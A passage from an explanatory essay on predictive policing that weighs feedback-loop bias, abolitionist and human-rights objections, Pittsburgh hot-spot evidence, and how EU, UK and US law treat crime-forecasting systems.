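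Logging searches can also harm the people stopped. If officers record the person's name for every search that finds nothing, a later model may treat the number of times someone has been searched as a sign of risk, which would reinforce the feedback loop the log was meant to measure. The department can avoid this by storing the counts it needs for the calculation separately from names.

### The case for stopping

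Abolitionists object to how police use forecasts as well as to the data behind them. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles community group that campaigned against PredPol, sought to end such programmes rather than reform them. On this view, perfectly correcting the data would still leave the main injustice in place. Robbery and assault are often concentrated in poor neighbourhoods, so an accurate forecast would still send officers there, and the resulting stops, searches and use of force would fall mostly on people who had done nothing.

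In Pittsburgh hot spots that the models had selected well and police had left to ordinary patrols, at least 94% of weeks passed without a serious violent crime. Nearly everyone an officer met there was therefore uninvolved in the kind of crime the models predicted. This may do little harm if the officer's job is to talk to residents, but if the job is to search them, better forecasting doesn't make searches of innocent people less intrusive.

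Amnesty International UK's February 2025 report, *Automated Racism*, concludes that systems which use data to predict, profile and assess people's risk of involvement in crime breach the UK's human rights obligations and should be prohibited. Sacha Deshmukh, its chief executive, said that the systems "serve only to supercharge racism". Amnesty found at least 33 British police forces using predictive systems, almost three-quarters of the total.

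The number of forces shows how common the technology is, but it doesn't measure how much any system changed whom police stopped. Plainfield's officers, for example, had PredPol and ignored it. High stop-and-search in a place with predictive software doesn't prove that the software caused it, since police were often there already. But the rights argument doesn't depend on measuring a feedback loop. If it is wrong to treat people as suspects because of where they live or whom they know, it is wrong even when one forecast has no effect on the next.

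Supporters of forecasting reply that patrols will continue without the software. Commanders will choose where to send them from habit or their own reading of the same records, and in the Colombian experiment experienced captains often misread such records. Their choices would also be harder to examine. Journalists could compare millions of PredPol forecasts with census data because the software had stored them, while a sergeant's instructions at the start of a shift may not be recorded.

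They also point out that in Pittsburgh, the treated hot spots had 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims of serious violence than the comparison ones, a fall of 39.7%. This is the best evidence that forecast-led policing can protect minority residents without many arrests. Fitzpatrick and colleagues still call for studies of community relations, because arrests are only one way patrols can harm people.

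These results support the patrols more than the software. Most of the difference in crime was in the chronic hot spots, which a simple 12-month average had identified, so a department could give up its neural network and keep most of the apparent benefit. Withdrawing the patrols as well could lose that benefit, unless something else protected the same people.

Some of that protection might not involve police. A city could use a forecast to decide where to repair street lights or send outreach workers, who don't write arrest reports. The forecast would then no longer feed the loop by sending out patrols that create new records, although residents' reports would still skew the choice of streets. The case for ending a system's use is strongest where it singles out individuals for coercive visits and nobody has shown that it prevents violence, as in Chicago. The case is weaker where forecasts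 direct brief, visible patrols that rarely lead to searches or arrests.

### What the law allows

European Union law distinguishes between predicting crime by person and by place. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

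The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover crime forecasting in general. A system may support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity, though the Act then classes it as high-risk. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the European Commission's guidelines also exclude location-based forecasts and predictions of individuals' administrative offences from the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the Act requires a case-by-case assessment.

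A list that scored people only on their associates and background could therefore be illegal in the EU. The ban would not cover software like PredPol, the kind of system researchers have studied most in their work on feedback. It also exempts administrative offences, so whether it applies to tax and benefit checks could depend on whether the agency is looking for a crime or a breach of its rules.

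Britain has no equivalent ban. Police forecasts fall under general law, mainly the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010. The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups, but not to achieve equal results. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. A force that buys a crime forecast without testing it may be open to the same challenge.

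No federal statute in the United States prohibits police from forecasting crime. A White House memorandum of April 2025 set safeguards for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, but it does not bind city police. The clearest prohibitions are local. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's earliest customers, banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed within a year.

The effect of a local ban depends on how it defines predictive policing. RAND's definition would include even the 12-month average in Pittsburgh, and a ban that broad could prevent a department from ranking streets by last year's robberies. A ban on commercial software alone would still let police use ordinary density maps, which also made patrols more uneven over time in several of the Baltimore simulations.
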